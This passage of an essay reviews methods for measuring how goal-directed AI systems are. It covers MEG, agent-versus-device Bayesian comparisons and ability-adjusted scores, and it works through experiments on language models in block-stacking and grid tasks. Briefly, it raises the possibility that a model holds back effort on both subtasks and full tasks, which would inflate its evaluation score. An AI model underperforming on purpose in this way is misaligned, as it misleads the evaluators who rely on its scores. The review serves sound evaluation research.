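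where s′ is the next situation and the sum runs over the actions d′ available in it. This resembles planning ahead, except that it assumes the system will be just as imperfect later as it is now. The predicted policy again gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β · Q).

To find the right β when the utility function is known, the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats three steps:

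1. Compute the predicted policy for the current β.
2. Compare the average utility that the real system achieves with the average utility that the predicted policy achieves.
3. Raise β if the real system does better, lower it if the real system does worse, and stop when the two match.

The matching β also gives the best prediction, because accuracy as a function of β has a single peak. For a perfectly competent system, β grows without bound, but the score still approaches its limit. Researchers must be able to run different policies in the environment, so a recording of past behavior isn't enough, but they don't need a full causal model of the environment.

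When nobody knows which utility function to test, as is often the case, MacDermott and colleagues take a class of utility functions and use the highest score that any of them achieves. If utility may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: cheese is better, cheese is worse, or it makes no difference. For larger problems, they represent the utility function with a small neural network and adjust the network together with β. This search can get stuck below the true maximum, so its result is only a lower bound.

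A natural measure of coverage is the known-utility score of an identified objective divided by the unknown-utility score, which measures how much better than chance the best goal in the class predicts the behavior. MacDermott and colleagues don't compute this ratio, but their experiments contain the numbers for it.

### What the CliffWorld experiments imply for coverage

Both experiments took place in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it an extra square up. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

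In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and the back column. The scores are totals over all the agent's moves, and the last column is the ratio of the other two.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Best score found for any utility function | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
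| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 | 110% |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 | 67% |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 | 50% |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 | 53% |

The score for the true reward falls as the goal grows, apart from a small rise at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies succeed when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The true reward is itself a function of the agent's position, so the figure of 110% means that the search for the best utility function missed the maximum.

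With three goal squares, researchers who had identified the agent's reward perfectly would report coverage of 50%, even though every move the agent made was optimal for that reward. The agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better. Whether this narrower function is the agent's real goal is an example of Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of granularity. A goal and a more detailed version of it can fit the same behavior, and it is hard to say in general which one a system has. Here the extra detail comes from the layout of the grid. If the near squares became unavailable, an agent that pursued the original reward would go to the far ones. The denominator includes that detail as part of a goal, so a correct objective appears to be only half complete.

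The other experiment replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the true reward fell, as expected, from 2.4 to almost nothing, and the best score for any utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.09. It is surprising that at 10% random moves the true reward's score was only 9% of the best score, since the agent was still pursuing that reward in at least nine moves out of ten. This is probably because a maximum-entropy policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, while random moves sometimes take the agent over a cliff regardless of how much reward that loses. A single β cannot fit both the agent's skill and its occasional falls. A utility function that doesn't penalize falling can fit them better, though it misdescribes what the agent was pursuing.

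### Means that score at least as high as ends

A mouse that presses a lever to get cheese wants the lever down only as a means to the cheese, and a good definition would distinguish the means from the end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG cannot always do so. Their theorem on *pseudo-terminal goals* covers cases in which a system's decisions affect an end only through an intermediate step. In these cases, the highest score for utility functions over the intermediate step is at least as high as the highest score for utility functions over the end.

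The proof starts with any utility function over the end, here the cheese, and gives each position of the lever a utility equal to the average utility of what follows from it. Since the mouse affects the cheese only through the lever, that average doesn't depend on the mouse's policy. Every policy therefore has the same average utility under both functions, so they lead to the same predictions. This means a goal about the lever can predict anything that a goal about the cheese can, and may predict more.

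Suppose the mouse must press one of two levers. The left releases cheese 90% of the time and the right 10%, and the mouse always presses the left. "Get cheese" and "press the left lever" both score 0.69. Now suppose both levers release cheese 90% of the time and the mouse still always presses the left. All policies then yield the same amount of cheese, so "get cheese" scores 0, while "press the left lever" still scores 0.69.

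MacDermott and colleagues see an advantage in this. An agent that pursues an outcome next week must also appear goal-directed toward whatever leads to it tomorrow, so researchers can find evidence of goals without following consequences far into the future. But it is a serious weakness for measuring coverage. Researchers who find the lever objective inside the mouse and miss the cheese can report 100% coverage, and that figure does not show that the mouse would leave the lever alone if the cheese ran out.

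Changing the link between a means and an end can show which one an agent is pursuing. When Arghal and colleagues placed a locked door between their language model and the goal square, the model collected the key in every run, compared with 17% of runs without a door. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because the later moves also affect whether the agent arrives, but anyone who had seen only the runs with a door would have the same trouble telling the means from the end. The model treated the key mostly as a means, but it also had some preference for the key itself. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time.

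### Habits that reach the cheese

MEG depends only on what a system does in the situations it meets, so a habit that gets the cheese in all of those situations scores the same as a plan. Suppose a lamp in the corridor always lights up on the side where the cheese is. One mouse looks for the cheese and walks to it. Another has learned to run to the lamp, and would do so even if it didn't care about cheese. Both score 0.69 for "reach the cheese", and the definition counts everything they both do as goal-directed.

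MEG also can't identify which forks belong in the denominator when behavior is mixed, as with the earlier mouse that pursued the cheese at 60 forks and turned right out of habit at 40. Half of the habitual turns also led toward the cheese, so the mouse moved toward it at 80 of the 100 forks. If every fork matters equally, its MEG per fork is 0.19, the same as for a mouse that always pursues the cheese but errs 20% of the time. The 20 habitual turns toward the cheese raise the score as much as deliberate ones would, and the 20 away from it lower the score as much as errors in pursuit of the cheese would.

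MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's MEG score depends on the choice of variables. If utility may depend on the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, so they advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. A similar problem affects random policies. A utility function that scores each action by the logarithm of its probability predicts the policy exactly at β = 1, provided no action has probability zero, so the goal accounts for everything predictable about the policy. If a system is pursuing something that nobody measured, its score will be misleadingly low. Recording an outcome as yes or no instead of in detail can also change the score. They therefore recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals, and a low score as a lack of evidence.

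Their other main limit is that scores can change a lot when a system meets different situations. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of an environment and get very different scores, even though they would act identically everywhere else. In the maze-solving network's training mazes, "reach the cheese" would score close to the maximum. In the mazes where the routes split, the network succeeds 71.4% of the time, which gives a score of only 0.09 out of 0.69, or 14% of the maximum, if each run counts as one choice between two routes.

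MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might tell true goals from spurious ones by changing the environment and checking which goals still predict the behavior, but they leave that to future work. Moving the lamp away from the cheese would distinguish their two mice, but researchers would think to do this only if they already suspected that the lamp mattered.

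## Counting behavior that a goal explains better than a fixed rule

The mouse that runs to the lamp gets a full MEG score because MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, and some goal can predict almost any regular behavior better than that. A stricter definition compares the goal with fixed rules such as "run to the lamp", and counts behavior as goal-directed only if the goal explains it better than those rules do. Orseau, McGill and Legg worked out such a comparison in *Agents and Devices* (2018), six years before MEG.

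They describe a system as an *agent* when they explain its behavior by a goal, and as a *device* when they explain it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Since both descriptions are always possible, they calculate which one fits better:

1. List the possible goals and give each a prior weight. For each goal, compute how probable the observed actions would be if the system were pursuing it. The weighted average is the *agent mixture*, M_g.
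2. Do the same for a list of rules to get the *device mixture*, M_d.
3. Start from even odds between the two and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

If the observed actions are three times as probable under the agent mixture as under the rule mixture, the probability of "agent" is 75%. Listing more rules doesn't automatically make the rule explanation more probable, because the weights must add up to 1 and each rule on a long list gets little weight.

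Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is best described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". For a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network takes a board position and outputs a move, and it plays well even without searching through future positions. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so it counts as an agent even though it only reacts to the current position.

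### Circles, balloons and random walks

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent mixture contained four equally weighted goals, one per balloon. Each agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The mixture averages over all error rates ε from 0 to 1.

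A device's behavior depends only on its last move and what is in the next cell in that direction. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 contexts and 4^24 deterministic rules, which is more than 10^14. Devices can also be unreliable, so the mixture allows any probabilities for the four actions in each context.

The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to a trajectory, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

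| Trajectory | Devices | Agents | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | almost 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | almost 1 |
| Toward one balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 1 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

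A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues note that one could say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that this explanation loses its appeal once the simple rule is known.

For the trajectory that changes direction, the agent mixture allows the goal to switch. The probability of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1), which falls over time. Without switching, the agents' figure is 92.14 and devices explain the trajectory much better. Whether the trajectory belongs in the denominator of coverage therefore depends on whether researchers let goals change partway through.

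The random walk shows a different weakness. Guessing among four actions for 100 steps would score 100 · ln 4, or 138.6, so both mixtures did worse than guessing. The probability of "agent" measures only which description fits better, and both can fit badly. Anyone who uses it to decide which behavior counts should also require the goal to predict that behavior better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues kept this comparison with chance when they dropped the devices.

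### Ten steps along a corridor

A short calculation shows how much the result depends on the list of rules. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right along a corridor, and each is the only best action for reaching the red balloon. If T⁺ of T steps are best for a goal, and there is always exactly one best action out of four, the formula of Orseau and colleagues gives the steps the probability

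1 ÷ [ (T + 1) · C(T, T⁺) · 3^(T − T⁺) ]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. For ten out of ten, this is 1/11. The red balloon has a weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture gives about 1/44, provided the steps lead away from the other balloons.

For the devices, all ten steps occur in one context: the last move was to the right and the next cell is empty. If a context occurs n times and the four actions are taken n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, its probability is

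3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! ÷ (n + 3)!

Under the device mixture, ten identical actions have probability 6 · 10! ÷ 13!, or 1/286. The probability of "agent" is then (1/44) ÷ (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87. The goal explains the actions better because it already specifies which action to expect, whereas the device mixture initially gives all four actions equal probability in this context.

But "keep going straight" is an obvious rule, and researchers might reasonably give it a weight of 0.1 within the device mixture. It predicts all ten steps with certainty, so the probability the mixture assigns to those steps rises to 0.1 + 0.9/286, or about 0.103, and the probability of "agent" falls to about 0.18. Part of this drop comes from an unfair comparison, because the new rule never makes mistakes while the agents have an unknown error rate. If the rule has an unknown error rate too, the probability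 of "agent" is 0.65.

| Device mixture | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| With "keep going straight", never wrong | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| With "keep going straight", unknown error rate | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The triangle makes the same moves in every row, so whether its trip enters the denominator depends on the list of rival rules. In the last row, the goal and the rule predict the same steps, so a longer corridor cannot raise the goal's probability above 0.71, the value implied by the prior weights alone (0.25 for the balloon against 0.1 for the rule).

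### Choosing the rival rules

One way to avoid picking rules by hand is to include every rule that a computer could follow, with a weight that halves for each extra bit in its description. Orseau and colleagues point out that a planning program combined with a goal is itself a computable rule, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. This limits how strong the evidence for "agent" can get, however long the record. Penalizing rules that take a long time to compute loosens this limit, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because agents aren't penalized for the computation their planning takes. They suggest correcting this by penalizing the length of goals twice as heavily, which is another choice that changes the answer.

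Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°. The goal "set the temperature to 20°" fits it perfectly, so, as with the twitching robot, only some further principle can dismiss that goal as meaningless. Researchers who report coverage should therefore publish their list of rules and the weights along with the result.

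The even odds at the start are also a choice, and human intuition is a poor guide to better odds because observers seem to credit others with more planning than people actually do. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a map on which someone repeatedly took the shortest route home from work. Then a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen the old route taken twice, 94% expected the person to take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen it taken eight times. Gershman and colleagues contrast this with research on virtual mazes, where most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions.

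A much richer list of rules is now practical. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs that could explain what someone had done so far, and weighted the programs by Bayes' rule. In a grid where people and scripted agents moved around and carried blocks, these programs predicted the next action better than a method that infers goals and beliefs. They also predicted better in a household simulator where language models did chores, and programs inferred in one grid still outperformed the alternatives in a new one.

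This is a reason not to test a goal only against simple rules, but it doesn't show that the people and agents lacked goals. The goal-inference method may have been weak, and human observers predicted better than the programs on tasks like moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A program can also contain a goal. For example, a program that looks for toys and carries them to chairs has the form of a rule, but it is hard to describe without mentioning its purpose.

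### Policies that suit many random rewards

Xu and Rivera avoid listing goals by drawing reward functions at random. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a random action for every state. The other gives every transition between states a random reward from −1 to 1, then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) ÷ P(π | random actions)

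With ten states and four actions there are about 1.05 million policies, and choosing actions at random makes each equally likely. A policy that comes up for one in 10,000 random reward functions is about 105 times as likely under random rewards as under random actions, so its G is about 105. Computing these probabilities directly is rarely feasible, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from random rewards and from random actions. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from random rewards, then G = p ÷ (1 − p), so p = 0.8 means G = 4.

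In a second version, only a few transitions get a reward and the rest get almost none. These *sparse* rewards represent simple goals and should favor policies that look further ahead. Xu and Rivera compare the resulting policies either with random ones or with policies for ordinary, dense rewards.

The ratio is worse than the device mixture at ruling out heuristics. Under random actions, "always go left" is exactly as likely as any other combination of actions, so the ratio doesn't account for a rule's simplicity. A simple rule that is optimal for many reward functions scores as highly goal-directed. Xu and Rivera call their random policies a rough approximation of the device mixture.

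They first tested the ratio on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems with ten states. In each state, one action left the system where it was. The best clue to whether a policy came from rewards or from random actions was how often it stayed put, followed by how many other states it could reach. Optimal policies plausibly keep moving until they find a rewarding area, but so would a policy that followed the heuristic "never stay put". The classifiers could not distinguish sparse from dense rewards in these problems. When the transitions were fully random, the optimal policies were spread so evenly over all possible policies that there was little for the ratio to detect.

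The next test used Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi fetches and delivers a passenger on a grid. The classifiers learned to tell policies trained on sparse random rewards from those trained on dense ones, but further checks went badly:

- Xu and Rivera took policies trained to play Taxi and replaced about half of the actions that stayed put with moves. The classifiers assigned the altered policies to the random-reward class even more firmly than the originals.
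- They changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops and the policy no longer made sense for any goal, by one definition of coherence. The ratings hardly changed.

They call the Taxi results inconclusive and count the second check as evidence against their classifiers. One would expect both results if the classifiers had mostly learned to detect movement.

In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could then rank new copies, fine-tuned on a different set of math problems, by how sparse their training had been. Sparse training therefore leaves a detectable trace in this one model. The experiment never checked whether the sparsely trained copies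 pursued any goal, so it can't establish that the trace is goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object to inferring goals from sparsity, and Xu and Rivera concede that the classifier may have picked up quirks of the fine-tuning process.

Later researchers have mostly replaced these comparisons instead of refining them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines only whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with some set of beliefs and goals, not whether a rule would predict better. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle. Arghal and colleagues cite Xu and Rivera, but they score their language model's moves against an optimal policy and test no rival rule. They also rotated, mirrored and transposed their grids and swapped the start with the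 goal, and found no significant change in performance. This is some evidence against a bias toward particular layouts, but it is consistent with many other heuristics.

### Simple, complex and mixed heuristics

The comparison with devices works well for simple heuristics that researchers have included. It correctly excluded the circles and the wall-following, which MEG might count as goal-directed if they happened to lead to a balloon. A simple heuristic missing from the list can still be mistaken for a goal. For example, the devices in the gridworld see only one cell ahead, so none could express "run to the lamp" if the lamp were farther away.

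Complex heuristics are a harder problem because they tend to count as goal-directed even if the list of rules is complete. AlphaGo's policy network is a heuristic, and it counts as an agent only because its rule takes so long to write down. Under this definition, the denominator therefore excludes heuristics that are short to describe but includes long ones that serve a goal well. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict the system in familiar situations, but it is a serious flaw for someone who wants to know whether the system would find new ways to reach its goal when the old ones fail.

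The method fails most clearly on policies that mix goals and habits. Suppose the earlier mouse pursues the cheese at 60 forks and turns right out of habit at 40, with the cheese on the right at half the forks in each group. As before, the goal predicts 80 of the 100 turns. A device that cannot tell the forks apart can be fitted only to the totals of 70 right turns and 30 left turns. With two exits per fork and only one goal on the list, the same formulas favor "agent" by about 55,000 to 1, so all 100 forks enter the denominator, including the 40 where the mouse turned right out of habit.

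Now suppose that the habit takes over only at familiar-looking forks and that the devices can detect which forks look familiar. They then predict the 40 habitual turns almost perfectly but do no better than chance on the other 60. The odds become about 183 to 1 in favor of "device", which removes all 100 forks from the denominator. The denominator should include 60 forks, but neither comparison can produce that number because each classifies the whole record at once.

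### From whole systems to single decisions

Measuring coverage requires counting single decisions, but neither method scores them. Xu and Rivera's ratio applies to a complete policy, including what it would do in states the system never visits, and can't score a single action. The probability of "agent" applies to a trajectory, though researchers can compute it for any part of it.

The evidence from a trajectory can be split into steps, but the result isn't a usable label. In the corridor, once the goal is fixed, the first step doubles the odds in favor of the goal over the original device mixture, while the tenth, an identical step, raises them by only 18%. The tenth step adds less because the device mixture predicts it better after the earlier steps, and that improvement is unrelated to why the triangle moved.

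A better approach is to add hypotheses that assign some decisions to a goal and others to a rule. The switching prior is a start, but as Orseau and colleagues use it, the system can switch only from one goal to another, never to a device. For the mouse, researchers could add the hypothesis "go to the cheese at unfamiliar forks and turn right at familiar ones". With a separate unknown error rate for each kind of fork, this hypothesis gives the 100 turns a probability of 1/61 · 1/41, or 1/2501. That is more than 10^17 times the probability under the device mixture that can recognize familiar forks, so the new hypothesis would end up more probable even with a tiny prior weight. It also puts exactly the right 60 forks in the denominator.

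This works because a visible cue marks the habitual forks. Without a cue, researchers can still estimate how often each kind of control operates. According to *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023), mixed behavior is most commonly modeled as a linear combination of habitual and goal-directed control. Of the 50 forks with the cheese on the left, the mouse turned left at 30, so it must have been pursuing the cheese there, and right at the other 20, where it must have been acting from habit. At the 50 forks with the cheese on the right, both kinds of control predict a right turn. If habit takes over equally often wherever the cheese is, about 30 of those turns were also goal-directed. The record doesn't show which 30, but giving each of the 50 turns a weight of 0.6 brings the denominator to the correct total of 60.

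## Deciding whether mistakes count as goal-directed

The estimate of 60 goal-directed forks assumes that every turn away from the cheese came from habit, but some of those turns could have been mistakes. The mouse missed the cheese at 20 forks, all with the cheese on the left. A mouse that always wanted the cheese but sometimes failed to turn left because of a bad leg, or sometimes thought it smelled cheese on the right, could leave the same record. In either case, all 100 forks belong in the denominator.

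An agent that misses a goal may lack the ability to reach it, hold a false belief about its situation, or not be pursuing it. Mistakes that come from inability or false belief should stay in the denominator, because the agent was still aiming for the goal. Behavior should be left out only if it wasn't aimed at any goal.

Biology offers some support for counting mistakes as goal-directed. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed activity is the kind that can go wrong. Blood platelets, for example, detect injuries indirectly, by reacting to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injured vessels expose. A clot that blocks an artery is a mistake, but clotting is still directed at stopping blood loss. However, this account is too broad to settle which behavior belongs in the denominator. It also allows learned cues to trigger goal-directed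 action, so it would probably count the mouse that runs to the lamp out of habit.

### Judging performance against ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with inability by comparing an agent with the best it could have done itself. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (return with full use of ability − random return)

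where *return* is the total reward on a task, averaged over runs. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly. One that does no better than random scores 0, and a score above 1 means that researchers underestimated its ability. The formula has the same shape as completeness, but it measures performance instead of prediction error, and each agent has its own ceiling.

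To estimate the ceiling, Everitt and colleagues split a task into subtasks and test each one alone. In their simplest task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. They then proceed as follows:

1. In separate runs, ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
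2. Take the block heights from the tower runs, add a recorded error to each, and pick the two blocks that now look tallest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the true heights of the resulting towers. This is the return with full use of ability.
4. Do the same with two blocks picked at random to get the random return.

Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 7 cm tall. The possible two-block towers are 18, 17 and 15 cm, so picking at random gives 16.67 cm on average. When its only job is to measure a block, one agent averages ten readings. With measurements that accurate, it would nearly always find the best tower, so its ceiling is 18 cm. In the tower task, however, it takes only one reading per block, so the 8 cm block looks shorter than the 7 cm block about 17% of the time, and the average tower is about 17.83 cm. Its score is (17.83 − 16.67) ÷ (18 − 16.67), or 0.87.

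A second agent takes one reading per block even when measuring is its only job. It builds the same towers, but its ceiling is also 17.83 cm, so it scores 1. Agents that behave identically in the tower task can therefore get different scores because of what they did in other tasks.

It is hard for researchers to turn the score into a denominator made of single moves. Every reading the first agent took and every block it stacked served the goal. It lost points for readings it never took, and researchers can't remove those missing readings from a count of moves.

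### What the block experiments found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. Besides the tallest-tower task, the models had to:

- divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible;
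- build those towers while the environment sometimes replaced their actions with random ones or interrupted them with text from Wikipedia;
- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was within the margin of error. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but continued without doing so.

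The score clearly differed from performance. No model built the two equal towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well as their subtask results predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but no better than the others at the full task.

The Gemini models usually did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when the models did the whole task on their own, so long conversations were not the main reason for the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below the best it could build.

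These results depend on the models trying harder in the subtasks than in the full tasks. Everitt and colleagues argue that otherwise the models would have scored 1 or conversation length would have explained the difference. That is good evidence that the subtasks reveal some unused ability, but a model could still hold back in both. Its ceiling would then be too low and its score too high, as with the agent that never takes a second reading.

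Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that different combinations of a goal and a way of planning for it can explain the same behavior. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't settle which combination is right, and neither does preferring the simplest one. For example, a mouse that runs to the corner may have the goal of reaching the corner, or it may have the goal of reaching cheese and be bad at it. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to assume something about what the mouse can do.

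The score is also unreliable for agents that can do only slightly better than random, because the formula divides by a number close to zero and small errors in the estimates change the score a lot. For agents that can't do better than random, the score is undefined. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and suggest that the ability-based approach could in theory handle such cases, but the stone's ceiling equals its random return, so its score is 0 ÷ 0.

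Habits can also distort the result. Everitt and colleagues counted readings in the measuring subtask as a separate sign of persistence. They note that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so this count doesn't distinguish habitual from deliberate behavior. Such a loop could also affect the main score, because the extra readings would improve the model's height estimates and raise its ceiling. The model would then seem to be making less than a full effort in the tower task.

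The paper tested only the goal stated in the prompt, which is its most important limit for measuring coverage. It notes that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring carefully. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity. If so, its behavior is goal-directed and belongs in the denominator, even though the goal "build the tallest tower" doesn't explain it. A low score therefore shows that a model isn't fully pursuing the stated goal, but not that the rest of its behavior has no goal.

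No direct replication on newer models seems to have been published. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), on tasks that required an external tool, the version of Qwen3-235B without such reasoning often judged correctly that it needed the tool but failed to call it. These cases were about 43 percentage points more common than the reverse, compared with 2 points for the reasoning version. The slacking found in early 2025 may therefore be much weaker in reasoning models.

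### Judging moves against the agent's own map

Mistakes caused by false beliefs need a different correction, which judges each move by what the agent believed. Arghal and colleagues tried this in their grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes without loops. For each combination of size and wall density, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. Every prompt included the full current grid as text.

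Their decoder used the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, to label each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It labeled about 70 to 75% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls.

They then calculated the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map. The last column below includes moves that were optimal on the true grid, the decoded map, or both.

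| Grid size | Optimal on the true grid | Share of the other moves optimal on the decoded map | Total after excusing those moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 48.3% | 98.6% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 42.4% | 97.2% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 74.2% | 95.9% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 64.5% | 92.7% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 60.1% | 91.5% |

On the largest grids, the correction raises the share of moves explained by "reach the goal square" from 78.7% to about 91.5%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate internal maps, not a lack of goal-directedness, can account for a substantial share of the failures. Excluding the reclassified moves from the denominator would have almost the same effect, raising the share to about 90% (78.7% out of the remaining 87.2%). The figure therefore depends mainly on whether these moves stay in the denominator as unexplained.

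The total of 91.5% is too generous, however, because it accepts a move that is optimal on either map. If the model acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the true grid does, but 78.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 78.7% on the true grid. These figures imply that about 13% of moves were optimal only on the decoded map and another 13% only on the true grid. A false belief could account for the first group, but it wouldn't explain why the model so often made the right move when that move was not optimal on the decoded map.

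If the decoded map is imprecise, some mistakes will also count as goal-directed by chance. In the mazes without loops, there is only one best move from each square, and 37.4% of mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. If the map's best move were unrelated to the model's choice and all directions were equally likely, the two would still match in about a quarter of mistakes. In nearly open grids, several moves are often equally good, so chance matches are more common. The share there reached 88.4%, but the model made few mistakes in those grids.

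Arghal and colleagues don't report how many mistakes a map would explain by chance. They could estimate this by giving each grid a false map with errors of the same size, unrelated to the model's activity, and counting how many of the mistaken moves would be optimal on it. The same check would help with another of their results. When they allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the maps explained more moves than the true grid did. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty, but adding any extra positions makes more moves optimal.

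It is also unclear whether the model used the decoded map at all. In a separate test on 7 by 7 grids, Arghal and colleagues took internal activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved and copied it into the original run, a technique called activation patching. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while patching all layers at once always did. They suggest that the information is spread across layers, which is plausible. But replacing the activity in every layer is close to replacing the grid itself, so this result doesn't show that the map decoded from one layer guides the model's moves.

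### Mistakes made with correct information

A follow-up study suggests that false beliefs explain only some of the model's mistakes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They decoded its internal activity and also asked it questions about the grid, such as whether the square to its left was a wall. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, and the model answered in a separate run, so it may not have used that information when it chose its move.

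Their larger samples suggest the same conclusion. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a move, and asked about the key, the door and the surrounding walls. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases the model switched from an optimal move to a worse one, and in 66 of them all six answers remained correct. These questions covered only part of what the model needed to know, so it may still have been wrong about the route.

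The written reasoning influenced the move much more strongly. When Okcu and colleagues replaced part of it with reasoning from another situation, the model gave an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move that had followed the substituted reasoning, and only 13 to 17% to its original move. Researchers who want to excuse a mistake as the result of a false belief should therefore look for that belief in the reasoning and check whether correcting it there also corrects the move.

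Other research has found that models make mistakes despite having correct information in quite different tasks. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. They calculated which option was worth trying next, and 89% of their written rationales were correct, but they often picked the best option they had already tried instead. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, manage a company's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a failing supplier, from noisy reports.

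All four models identified 84 to 88% of the hidden problems. Deb and Krishnan scored the models on a scale where 0 matches a simple reordering rule that ignores the reports and 1 matches a near-ideal planner that sees the same reports as the model. The scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. The two models below zero ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem, and they seem to have lost money by paying too much for protection. That looks more like poor judgment about costs than a lack of interest in the goal. The ceiling in the block experiments was adjusted to what each model can do, but the top of this scale isn't, so a low score could reflect either inability or lack of effort.

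Repeating the same situation can help researchers decide how to treat such mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually ran a model at least 30 times on each task and split its error into *bias*, the consistent part, and *variance*, the part that differs between runs. A mouse that takes a different wrong exit in each run has high variance, while one that always takes the same wrong exit has high bias. They found that, across several tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

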